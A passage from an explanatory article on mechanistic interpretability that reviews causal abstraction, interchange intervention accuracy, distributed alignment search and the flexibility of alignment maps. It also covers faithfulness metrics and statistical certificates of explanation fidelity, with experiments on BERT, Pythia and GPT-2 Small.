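They trained BERT and a BiLSTM, an older design that reads text in both directions, on 500,000 examples. On 10,000 test examples from the hardest version of the task, BERT was right 88.50% of the time and the BiLSTM 46.32%. This suggested that BERT might have learned something like the algorithm, so they tested 14 of the algorithm's intermediate variables one at a time, such as the relation between the two object phrases. For each variable, they tried a selection of places in BERT that might hold it. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and swapped activations for all 1 million ordered pairs at every place. The 154 experiments took an average of 1.15 hours each on a single graphics processor.

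As expected, BERT did not pass on every pair. To measure partial success, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted output. They also required at least one swap in the group to change the answer, since otherwise a location with no effect on the output could pass. BERT had partly learned the algorithm, since for almost all the variables they found sizeable groups in BERT and much smaller ones in the BiLSTM.

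The study also compared swaps with probes. Probes detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly every place the researchers examined, but swaps showed that only a few of these places affected the answer in the predicted way. The best match was in the fourth of BERT's 12 layers.

Within such a group the match is complete, which is a stronger result than a high average. But the researchers identified the group by running the swaps, and they had no description that would tell them whether a new sentence belonged to it. Such a guarantee therefore covers only a list of sentences, which isn't enough to establish robustness for a kind of sentence, including examples not yet tested.

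### Searching for variables that spread over many units

Trying places one by one has two drawbacks. There are far too many possible places and combinations to try them all. The method also assumes that each variable has its own group of units, but networks often spread a concept over many units, each of which also helps represent other concepts.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the difficulty with a second "and" network. Its two units hold the two inputs, treated as a point in the plane and rotated by 20 degrees. The network returns "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. For the inputs 0 and 1 the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and for 1 and 1 they are 0.60 and 1.28. If 0, 1 is the base and 1, 1 is the source, the explanation predicts that swapping the first unit will give "true".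 But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network returns "false".

Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees before the swap turns the base into 0, 1 and the source into 1, 1. Swapping the first coordinate then gives 1, 1. Rotated forward again, this becomes 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network returns "true". Every swap succeeds in these new coordinates, so the explanation was right about the network and looked wrong only because of the choice of units.

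Distributed alignment search looks for a suitable rotation automatically:

1. Choose a layer of the network and decide how many coordinates to give each variable of the explanation. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
4. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source, rotate the result back, and let the network finish its run.
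5. Compare the output with the one that the explanation predicts, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for many pairs, then measure the IIA.

Rotations are reversible, so turning the activations and turning them back loses nothing. Without the swap, the network would behave exactly as before.

Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a network that had learned the hierarchical equality task perfectly. They compared three explanations that all give the right answer for every input but differ in which intermediate results the network is supposed to compute. The table shows the best IIA for each explanation, alongside the best found by searching over groups of neighbouring units.

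| What the explanation's inner variables represent | Learned rotation | Groups of units |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.55 | 0.54 |

An IIA of about 0.5 is no better than guessing here, so the test clearly rejects the third explanation, which no test of outputs could have done. The older search would have missed the first explanation. However, these figures are the best of three attempts and come from the same pairs the search used to choose the rotation. They show that a good rotation exists for those pairs, but not that it works for others.

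A search can also succeed by finding accidental patterns. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by running the search on untrained networks whose answers were no better than chance. It could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it did when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers of the input. Rotations are a fairly narrow class of maps, and a search that could use any function would have far more ways to find such patterns.

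### Training a network to fit its explanation

Someone who can retrain a network can try to make it match a chosen explanation. Interchange intervention training starts with an explanation and an alignment map. For each base and source, the explanation determines what the output should be after a swap. Training makes the same swap in the network and adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to that answer, while the network also keeps learning from ordinary examples. In the first "and" network, one such adjustment raised the IIA from 81.25% to 100%.

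Geiger and colleagues proved that if the training error falls to zero over all pairs, the explanation is an abstraction of the network. In practice the error does not reach zero, and researchers measure the IIA on a sample. In one experiment, Geiger and colleagues used grids of four handwritten digits. The top left digit determines which of the other three to read: 0 to 3 mean the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left and 7 to 9 the bottom right. They left certain digits out of certain positions in the training grids, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, to test whether the network could handle unfamiliar combinations.

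| Training | Correct answers, training grids | Correct answers, test grids | IIA, training grids | IIA, test grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Standard, with extra grids made by swapping digits | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |

The standard network answered almost every training grid correctly and every test grid wrongly. Its IIA on the training grids was 88.80%, the lowest of the three, which might have served as a warning. Extra examples produced most of the improvement without any change inside the network.

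Extra examples do not always help in this way. On the language inference task, they gave BERT perfect accuracy on the evaluation set, but its IIA stayed very low. Interchange intervention training brought both close to 100% when the researchers placed the variable in the sixth layer or later. So two models with nearly perfect accuracy can differ greatly in how well the explanation describes them. In a task where a network follows written commands on a grid, however, the best version of this training reached an IIA of only 11.79% when the commands called for an unfamiliar direction and 8.49% when they called for longer routes.

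This training also changes the model, so it can produce a network that an explanation describes well, but it cannot show whether the explanation is true of the network a lender already uses.

### What an IIA of 100% on a sample leaves open

Suppose researchers draw 500 random pairs of inputs, swap one variable in each pair and get the predicted output every time. They have shown that the swap affected the output as the explanation predicts for those 500 pairs, at that place in the network and under that alignment map. If many of the swaps should have changed the answer, the agreement is very unlikely to be luck. Geiger and colleagues write that the higher the IIA, the more justified people are in reasoning about the explanation instead of the network. That is reasonable for inputs like those in the sample, but much less so for other inputs.

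Untested inputs are the most obvious gap. The standard network's IIA for the digit grids fell from 88.80% to 20.60% between two sets of grids that differed only in which digits appeared where. Testing can also miss rare faults within a single set. If unit A of the adding network held a wrong value only in runs on 9, 9, 9, swaps of *S*<sub>1</sub> would go wrong for the 1,000 pairs with this input as their source. A random sample of 500 from the million pairs would miss all 1,000 about 61% of the time. Sampling can support a bound on the share of failures, but only for pairs drawn in the same way.

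The definition of causal abstraction compares complete states, whereas IIA compares only outputs, so it can miss errors in intermediate variables. Researchers also tend to swap one variable at a time, which doesn't test how the variables behave together. Even a perfect score can fit more than one account of what a variable represents. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and found coordinates that seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. Within those coordinates, they also found a part that represented the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 98%. They concluded that BERT was storing the two words side by side at that point and had not yet computed the relation between them. A difference like this could change the answer to whether a model uses a particular fact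 about a person.

The alignment map also merges values, which can hide small influences. After its adjustment, the "and" network has an IIA of 100%, but its first unit still rises by 0.05 when the second input is true. The map counts both levels as "true", and the effect is too small to change any output. The explanation is therefore a correct abstraction, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the second input has no influence on the first unit.

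The parts of the network that the alignment map leaves out are the hardest to judge, because no swap changes them. In the network that returns the larger of two numbers, the simple model "half the sum plus half the gap" has an IIA of 100% on positive inputs, but it leaves out the third unit, which causes the errors when the sum is negative.

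## Why the map between network and explanation must be restricted

A perfect match between a network and an explanation can mean very little, because a flexible alignment map can do the explanation's work itself. The right adder shows how this happens. Its first unit holds the first number and its second holds the sum of the last two, so it never adds the first two together. Suppose it also has a third unit, which copies the second number and has no effect on the output. The three activations can then be recoded as

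*S*<sub>1</sub> = unit 1 + unit 3
*w* = unit 2 − unit 3
leftover = unit 3

This recoding is reversible, so an experimenter can swap *S*<sub>1</sub> between two runs and convert the result back into activations.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | *S*<sub>1</sub> | *w* | Leftover | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Source: 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
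| Base with *S*<sub>1</sub> from the source | 6 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 14 |

The explanation "it adds the first two numbers, then adds the third" predicts 14 and is right for every other swap too, because the map takes the missing information from the idle unit and does the addition itself. The explanation's IIA is therefore 100%, although it describes the steps of a different network.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

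Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such maps exist very widely. Their theorem applies to any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, and for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
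- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own unit, in the right order, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

Under these conditions, some reversible recoding of the layers makes the algorithm match the network under every interchange intervention. The proof builds the recoding layer by layer:

1. Recode the layer so that each coordinate alone identifies the layer's whole state. One real number can do this, because the states form a list and the real numbers are too numerous to list. Each coordinate then determines the value of its variable, and the spare coordinate keeps a record of everything computed so far.
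2. Consider the mixtures that swaps create by combining coordinates from different runs. Where no ordinary run produces a mixture, the map is free to send it to any unused activations.
3. Work out the answer that the algorithm predicts for each of these mixtures, and send the mixture to activations from which the rest of the network gives that answer. The third condition guarantees one such setting. Because small changes in activations cause only small changes in output, a whole region around it works too, so the supply never runs out.

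The resulting map is in effect an answer key. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting because building it requires perfect information about the network and its hidden states. They stress that the theorem shows only that the map exists. The map may be impossible to learn from limited data, and a learned map may fail on new inputs.

The second condition explains why this treatment failed on the original right adder. Its two units can hold the same values for different inputs, and no map can recover the information lost. The idle third unit supplied that information. Units that replace negative sums with zero can also lose information, but Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they tested. They also proved that transformers, the design behind most language models, almost surely produce different activations for different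 inputs when their weights are random. The proof assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers use rounded ones.

The last condition limits the problem to questions about how the network works, since anyone who knows that a network is correct on every input can already answer questions about its outputs without an explanation. If the map is unrestricted, a perfect match adds no evidence about the network's steps beyond what behavioural fidelity provides. A match is necessary for carrying conclusions over to the model, by Premise 3, but the theorem shows that it is not sufficient when the conclusion concerns how the model works.

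### Perfect scores for networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could learn such maps. They ran distributed alignment search with each of three classes of map: single units, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which can bend and stretch the activations as well as rotate them. They measured the IIA on pairs the search had not used.

On the hierarchical equality task, the explanation "compare each pair, then compare the results" matched the first layers of a trained network much better than the third when the maps were rotations, which might suggest that the network represents the comparisons early on. The difference disappeared with reversible neural networks as maps, which brought interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) close to perfect in every layer. These maps also reached more than 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing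 gives about 50%. The explanation that the network copies the first object stayed near 50% with every class of map. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the maps were too small to exploit it.

The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes, with saved copies from different stages of training. In the "indirect object identification" task, a text introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The explanation had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second.

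Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet the flexible maps achieved near-perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the explanation, though less closely, with the trained models of 31 million and 70 million weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because the models fail its last condition.

The 410-million-weight model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout, including before training. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. One- and two-layer maps reached that level only as training advanced, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model.

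A model with random weights has no method for naming recipients, so the map must have learned one. Researchers can easily check for this problem by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network and by comparing the IIA with the network's own accuracy. If the IIA is higher, the map is probably contributing some of the answers. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found a higher IIA even with rotations.

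### Which maps to allow

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that, on a naive account of computation, a physical system counts as running far too many programs, because someone can pair its successive states with the steps of almost any program. David Chalmers answered that the system's parts must also have causal relations that match the program's. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues treat the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, since its maps satisfy the causal requirement too.

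They nevertheless accept that these maps show a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense. Each intervention on the explanation still corresponds to a real manipulation of the network that has the predicted effect. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation, because people usually want to predict what a system will do in circumstances they have not observed. The choice of map matters for such predictions, and researchers have proposed several restrictions on it.

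Most studies allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations, partly because the next layer also starts from weighted sums and can easily use information stored this way. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But some small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols do store information non-linearly, representing each symbol as a vector whose direction gives the symbol and whose length gives its position.

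Linearity is therefore an assumption about the network, and it can be too strict. If a lending model stores religion non-linearly, a linear search may miss it, so failing to find it does not show that the model ignores religion. Linearity can also be too permissive. The recoding of the right adder is linear, but no rotation of those three units would have worked, so it matters which linear maps researchers allow.

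There is no reason to expect a map that has only memorised answers to generalise to new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with different names, the IIA was low. A map that reflects how the network itself handles names should have scored well on the new names too. Geiger and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate the variables a model uses in certain tasks. Those variables helped to predict whether the model would succeed on variants of those tasks, such as judging whether a price lies in a given range when the price is in Turkish lira.

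Requiring the map to generalise is the most relevant restriction for questions of robustness, fairness and safety, because these questions concern untested inputs. But a map's success with new names is little evidence that it will work with new languages, so the test inputs must differ from the training inputs in the same way as the inputs that the question concerns.

**Complexity.** Researchers who used probes had a similar problem, since a powerful probe can learn to compute a quantity that the network does not. They tried checking how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and favouring probes with short descriptions. Sutter and colleagues note that none of these settled the matter, and they know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. They recommend deciding case by case, with linear maps where there is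 reason to expect that the network stores information linearly. Comparing maps of different complexity may still be informative. For the 410-million-weight Pythia model, maps with four or eight layers came close to a perfect match even before training, but maps with one or two layers did so only as training advanced. This suggests that training moved the model towards the explanation.

### Many explanations for one network

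Even with very simple maps, many explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The explanations were combinations of logic gates, and the maps only divided the activations of chosen units into a range for "true" and a range for "false".

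Starting from the network, the researchers found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 ways to read each one as logic gates. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 alignment maps with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Widening the layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations per network from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment map with an IIA of 100%. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations but did not solve the problem, and neither did preferring the smallest circuit.

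Much larger networks might behave differently, but Méloux and colleagues argue that someone would have to show this. They also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

"Exclusive or" can be described as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These descriptions have different intermediate steps. If both are causal abstractions of the same network, each under its own map, then both correctly predict what happens when somebody manipulates the mapped activations. They conflict only if somebody also concludes that one of them describes the only way the network computes the function.

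A match can therefore support the claim that a network represents a concept and that changing this representation has a certain effect, but it cannot show that the network does not represent a concept the explanation leaves out. For example, an exact explanation of a lending model might have no intermediate variable for ethnicity, even though the model could still infer ethnicity from postcodes and another exact explanation might include it.

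### Testing the parts that the map leaves out

Leaving part of a network out of the map often amounts to claiming that the part does not matter, which IIA does not test. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid, using ten simulated systems with well-established high-level explanations. These included a gas of colliding particles, explained by the gas laws; transistors, explained by the logic gates they form; and a transformer that a compiler had built from a known program, which served as its explanation. The researchers wrote each alignment map by hand, then created invalid versions for the measures to detect.

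Measures based on interventions separated valid from invalid explanations most reliably. Measures based on outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information in internal states did worse, because a wrong explanation can agree with the system in all these respects. Six small tests with deliberate faults also revealed differences among the causal measures. The researchers' own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), was the only one to detect all six.

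| Fault in the explanation | IIA | CAE, unmapped parts left alone | CAE, unmapped parts disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable that scales the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Omits a backup path that two unmapped variables can activate | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Has a wrong intermediate value, which a later step corrects | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Gives an intermediate variable an effect on the output that it lacks | Detected | Detected | Detected |
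| Has a wrong rule for an internal value that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Denies an intermediate variable the effect on the output that it has | Missed | Detected | Detected |

In the third test, the system doubles its input to get *m* and then adds 3. The explanation triples the input to get *m*, then takes two-thirds of *m* and adds 3. Their outputs agree on every input, and also after a swap, because each model receives the value of *m* that it computes for the source input. But if an experimenter sets *m* to 6 in both, the system returns 9 and the explanation predicts 7.

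Two of the IIA results are puzzling under the usual definition of IIA. Swaps should expose the last fault in the table but cannot expose the fifth, because they never create a value that no input produces. The benchmark's version of IIA may differ from the usual one, so its overall score is weak evidence about IIA in general. But IIA's failure to detect faults in unmapped parts does follow from the usual definition.

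The CAE measures the gap between the two sides of the equation that defines causal abstraction, averaged over random interventions *i*:

CAE = average of *D*(Solve(*H*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub>), *τ*(Solve(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)))

Here *H* is the explanation, *L* is the low-level system, and *D* is a measure of distance, such as the squared difference, between the values of the variables being compared. One version of the calculation works as follows:

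1. Choose at random which of the explanation's variables to set, and to what values.
2. Choose low-level values that the map translates into these.
3. In some trials, also overwrite the unmapped parts of the system with random values, and change nothing in the explanation to match.
4. Run both models, translate the system's result and record the distance.
5. Average the distances over all the trials.

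Step 3 is stricter than the definition of causal abstraction. For example, "half the sum plus half the gap" is a correct abstraction of the network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, but it leaves out the third unit. Disturbing that unit changes the network's output but not the explanation's prediction. The CAE would count this as an error, even though the explanation is correct for every ordinary run on positive numbers. This strictness is useful here because the omitted unit causes the network's mistakes on other inputs.

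About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations. The number needed depends on how rare the fault is, not on the size of the network. If a fault appears in one intervention in 1,000, about 3,000 random interventions give a 95% chance of seeing it.

The benchmark has limits as a guide to AI models. None of its ten systems is a trained neural network, and only two have any unmapped parts, so the case for disturbing them rests on those two and on the small tests. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that the CAE evaluates whichever map it is given and cannot prevent somebody from contriving one. The recoded right adder illustrates this. For any values of *S*<sub>1</sub>, *w* and the leftover coordinate, its output is

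unit 1 + unit 2 = (*S*<sub>1</sub> − leftover) + (*w* + leftover) = *S*<sub>1</sub> + *w*

The CAE is therefore zero, even when the leftover coordinate is random noise.

### What a proof must state about its map

That line of algebra is also a valid proof that "it adds the first two numbers, then adds the third" is a causal abstraction of the recoded network. Someone who heard only that the explanation was "provably faithful" would still come away with a false idea of the network's steps. To prevent this, a proof has to state:

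- **The map and its class.** Readers need the map itself, and they need to know whether its designers chose it from single units, rotations, all linear maps or something broader. They can then check whether an equally flexible map also fits an untrained copy of the network or a rival explanation.
- **The inputs.** The proof should name the set of inputs over which the match holds. If the designers fitted the map to examples, success on those examples alone is no evidence about others.
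- **The internal values.** A match may hold only for values that inputs can produce, or for any value that an engineer might set.
- **The unmapped parts.** The proof may leave them to run as usual, or it may show that the match survives whatever values they take.

For the right adder, the full statement would be that if *S*<sub>1</sub> means unit 1 plus unit 3, the match holds for all numbers and all internal values, whatever the leftover coordinate contains. The definition of *S*<sub>1</sub> shows that the map, not the network, adds the first two numbers.

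## Proofs, statistical certificates and estimates

The algebra for the recoded right adder covers every input. Claims that an explanation of a trained network is faithful usually rest on weaker evidence, and "provable" can mean several things. Suppose again that unit A of the adding network holds a wrong value only in runs on 9, 9, 9, so that 1,000 of the million possible swaps of *S*<sub>1</sub> fail. The table lists four possible claims about this network. They differ mainly in their quantifier, the word or phrase that determines how many cases a claim covers.

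| Kind of claim | Example | Quantifier and range | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee | Every swap gives the predicted output | Every pair in a stated set | One failed swap |
| Proved bound on an average | At least 99.9% of swaps give the predicted output | The average over a stated distribution, here all pairs with equal weight | 1,001 failed swaps |
| Statistical certificate | At least 99.4% do, with 95% confidence | The average over the distribution that supplied the sample | A full count below 99.4%, although a sound method may be wrong one time in 20 |
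| Point estimate | All 500 swaps in a sample did, so the IIA is about 100% | The sample, with no stated margin for other pairs | No particular result, because the claim has no margin of error |

The worst-case guarantee is false for this network, but both bounds are true. The 99.4% figure comes from the sample of 500 swaps. If fewer than 99.4% of all swaps succeeded, the chance of 500 successes in a row would be less than 5%.

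Researchers have produced all four kinds for real networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find circuits in vision models and guarantee that the circuits agree with the full model across a continuous region of inputs. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduces work ARC has supported on proving how well a model performs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays the same under limited edits to the dataset used to find it. This does not guarantee faithfulness, because a wrong circuit could also stay the same.

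A point estimate can be made without sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that sometimes estimated an event's probability to within 30% when that probability was 1/(100*N*), where *N* is the number of samples that could be drawn with similar compute. *N* samples would usually contain no such event. The result is still an estimate, because nothing bounds the method's error on a new network.

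### How many runs a certificate takes

Statistical certificates suit large networks because they require only the ability to run the network and intervene on it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out a general method. The researcher states a distribution *D* of inputs and a distribution *Π* of interventions, and chooses a score *Y* between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the average score over both distributions:

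*θ* = E[*Y*(*X*, *I*)], with *X* drawn from *D* and *I* from *Π*.

For an explanation, the score can be 1 when the network and the explanation give different outputs after matching interventions, and 0 when they agree. Fidelity is then 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is the mean score over the population of interventions. If the interventions are swaps, fidelity is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over all swaps in the population, which a sample can only estimate.

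Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. For *n* independent runs, the chance of an error larger than *ε* is at most 2e<sup>−2*nε*²</sup>. Setting this equal to *δ*, the risk of error that the researcher accepts, and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ log(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

For 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and log(40) is about 3.69. A margin of ±0.01 therefore takes 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. A margin of ±0.001 takes about 1.84 million, because ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many runs. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so sampling remains practical when there are too many inputs to list.

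Hoeffding's formula is conservative because it allows for scores that vary as much as possible. When almost every run succeeds, an exact calculation for yes-or-no scores, like the one behind the 99.4% figure, requires far fewer runs.

Searching for a good explanation increases the number of runs needed. A researcher who tests 1,000 candidates at 95% confidence and reports the best may well report one that scored well by luck. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide *δ* by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, a margin of ±0.01 then takes about 53,000 runs per candidate.

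### Why checking early breaks an ordinary interval

The formula also assumes that the researcher fixes *n* in advance, but people often check the results after 100 runs, check again after 200, and stop when the figure seems good enough. Each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to push the average past the target, and stopping there makes that fluctuation the final result. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives figures from Armitage and colleagues for a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The false alarm rate rises to 14.2% with five evenly spaced checks, 37.4% with 100, and 53.0% with 1,000.

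A confidence sequence solves this problem. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub>, … that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability:

P(*θ* is in *C*<sub>*n*</sub> for every *n* ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

The researcher can then stop at any time and for any reason. Asiaee's simplest version divides the permitted risk among the looks, with 6*δ*/(π²*n*²) for the look after run *n*. If *δ* is 5%, the first look gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%, and the infinite series adds up to 5%. A margin of ±0.01 then takes about 139,000 runs instead of 18,400. Howard and colleagues found better versions, with intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes. Halving the width takes about four times as many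 runs, so over that range these versions need at most roughly four times as many runs as ordinary intervals of the same width.

Asiaee's cheaper certificates use a technique from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). Suppose a sceptic maintains that an explanation's fidelity is only 0.90. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the outcome of each swap. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, a success multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05 and a failure multiplies it by 0.55. The game is fair if the sceptic is right, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum is at most one in 20. A gambler who gets there can therefore reject the sceptic's figure, and any lower one, with 95% confidence. In general, the gambler's money after *n* runs is

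*K*<sub>*n*</sub>(*m*) = (1 + *λ*<sub>1</sub>(*B*<sub>1</sub> − *m*)) × … × (1 + *λ*<sub>*n*</sub>(*B*<sub>*n*</sub> − *m*)),

where *m* is the sceptic's figure, *B*<sub>*t*</sub> is the result of run *t*, and *λ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the size of the bet, chosen before that run. The confidence sequence consists of the values of *m* against which the gambler has not yet reached 1/*δ*.

At the maximum bet, 62 successes in a row are enough to reject a success rate of 0.90. Asiaee's procedure, which adjusts the bet as results come in, took 64 runs to certify a network compared with itself, a comparison that can never fail. The simple Hoeffding version took 889 runs.

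### The certificate depends on the interventions

Asiaee first applied the method to a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has 512 units in its second inner layer. The candidate explanations were smaller networks that kept 64, 128 or 256 of these units, using four techniques to choose or merge them. Each trial ran two images and swapped each remaining unit's value between the two runs with a fixed probability. The table omits the technique that set units to zero, which had a fidelity of only about 0.10.

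| Smaller network | Fidelity, half of the units swapped | Fidelity, a tenth swapped | Runs to certify 0.90 at a tenth, Hoeffding | Runs to certify 0.90 at a tenth, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges units, keeps 64 | 0.462 | 0.929 | Not within 10,000 | 1,813 |
| Merges units, keeps 128 | 0.483 | 0.956 | 3,393 | 131 |
| Merges units, keeps 256 | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keeps the 128 most variable units | 0.493 | 0.917 | Not within 10,000 | 4,725 |
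| Keeps the 256 most variable units | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Keeps 256 units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

None of the smaller networks reached 0.90 when each unit had an even chance of being swapped, but several of the same networks did when the chance was one in ten. Lowering the swap probability makes high scores easier because at zero the test would measure only behavioural fidelity. The last row also shows that high fidelity does not imply an explanation in human concepts, since a network that has lost half of one layer at random provides none.

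The other main experiment used GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million weights, on the task of naming the person who receives something. The claim under test was that certain attention heads, components that move information between words, support this behaviour. Asiaee ran the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, then copied the chosen heads' activations from the normal run into the corrupted run. The score is the share of the model's lost preference for the right name that comes back:

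recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (normal − corrupted), limited to values from 0 to 1.

For a circuit of 13 heads, the betting method certified an average recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 runs and at least 0.95 after 357. The Hoeffding version needed 1,875 runs for 0.90. Three of the heads alone were certified at 0.90 after 110 runs, so the certificate shows little about what the other ten contribute.

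An average recovery of 0.90 is also compatible with no recovery on one prompt in ten. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which a published circuit for the same task differed most from the full model. For each of a million pairs of prompts, they ran the model on one prompt, keeping the circuit's signals and replacing the rest with signals from the other prompt. The KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's output probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical, averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

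Sampling can put a limit on the gap in all but the most extreme cases. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that with 1,282 independent samples, the 1,231st smallest gap has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile. For the 99.9th percentile at 99.9% confidence, their example takes 31,236 samples. No sample, however large, can rule out a worse case unless researchers know something more about the network.

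The choice of replacement signals can make a faithfulness score favour the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits on a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a year with a later one. They measured how often a standard faithfulness score favoured the circuit that reproduced the right behaviour less well on new prompts. This happened in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced the missing signals with signals from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros. Their test of which circuit is better also relies on signals from other prompts, so it is not an independent measure of the truth. But the rankings did depend on the replacement signals, and extra runs would not correct that. Asiaee likewise notes that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but cannot establish that the explanation captures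 the network's causal structure.

### Guarantees for part of the input space

When an explanation fails overall, it may still be exact for some inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that an IIA of 70% is hard to interpret. The explanation could be mostly right, or it could be completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and found that its middle layers did not fit any one order of addition. They therefore allowed different explanations for different inputs:

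1. Write down several simple explanations, such as "it has added the first two numbers by this layer".
2. For each explanation, test swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs.
3. Build up the largest group of inputs that a simple search can find on which one explanation reaches a chosen IIA, and assign the group to that explanation.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs.
5. Assign whatever is left to a trivial explanation, which says only that the layer contains the answer.

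The trivial explanation is always right but gives no information about the model's steps. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure an explanation's strength as the share of inputs it covers without the trivial one. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single explanations covered at most half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. When the researchers accepted an IIA of 80%, every explanation covered all the inputs, so the combinations had no advantage.

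At 100%, this is a worst-case guarantee for swaps within each group. But as in the 2021 study of language inference, there is no rule for assigning a new input to a group.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. The 2021 study required every pair of inputs in a group to pass swaps in both directions. Li and colleagues relax this requirement to 98% of pairs, because a few failed swaps can break up an otherwise good group.

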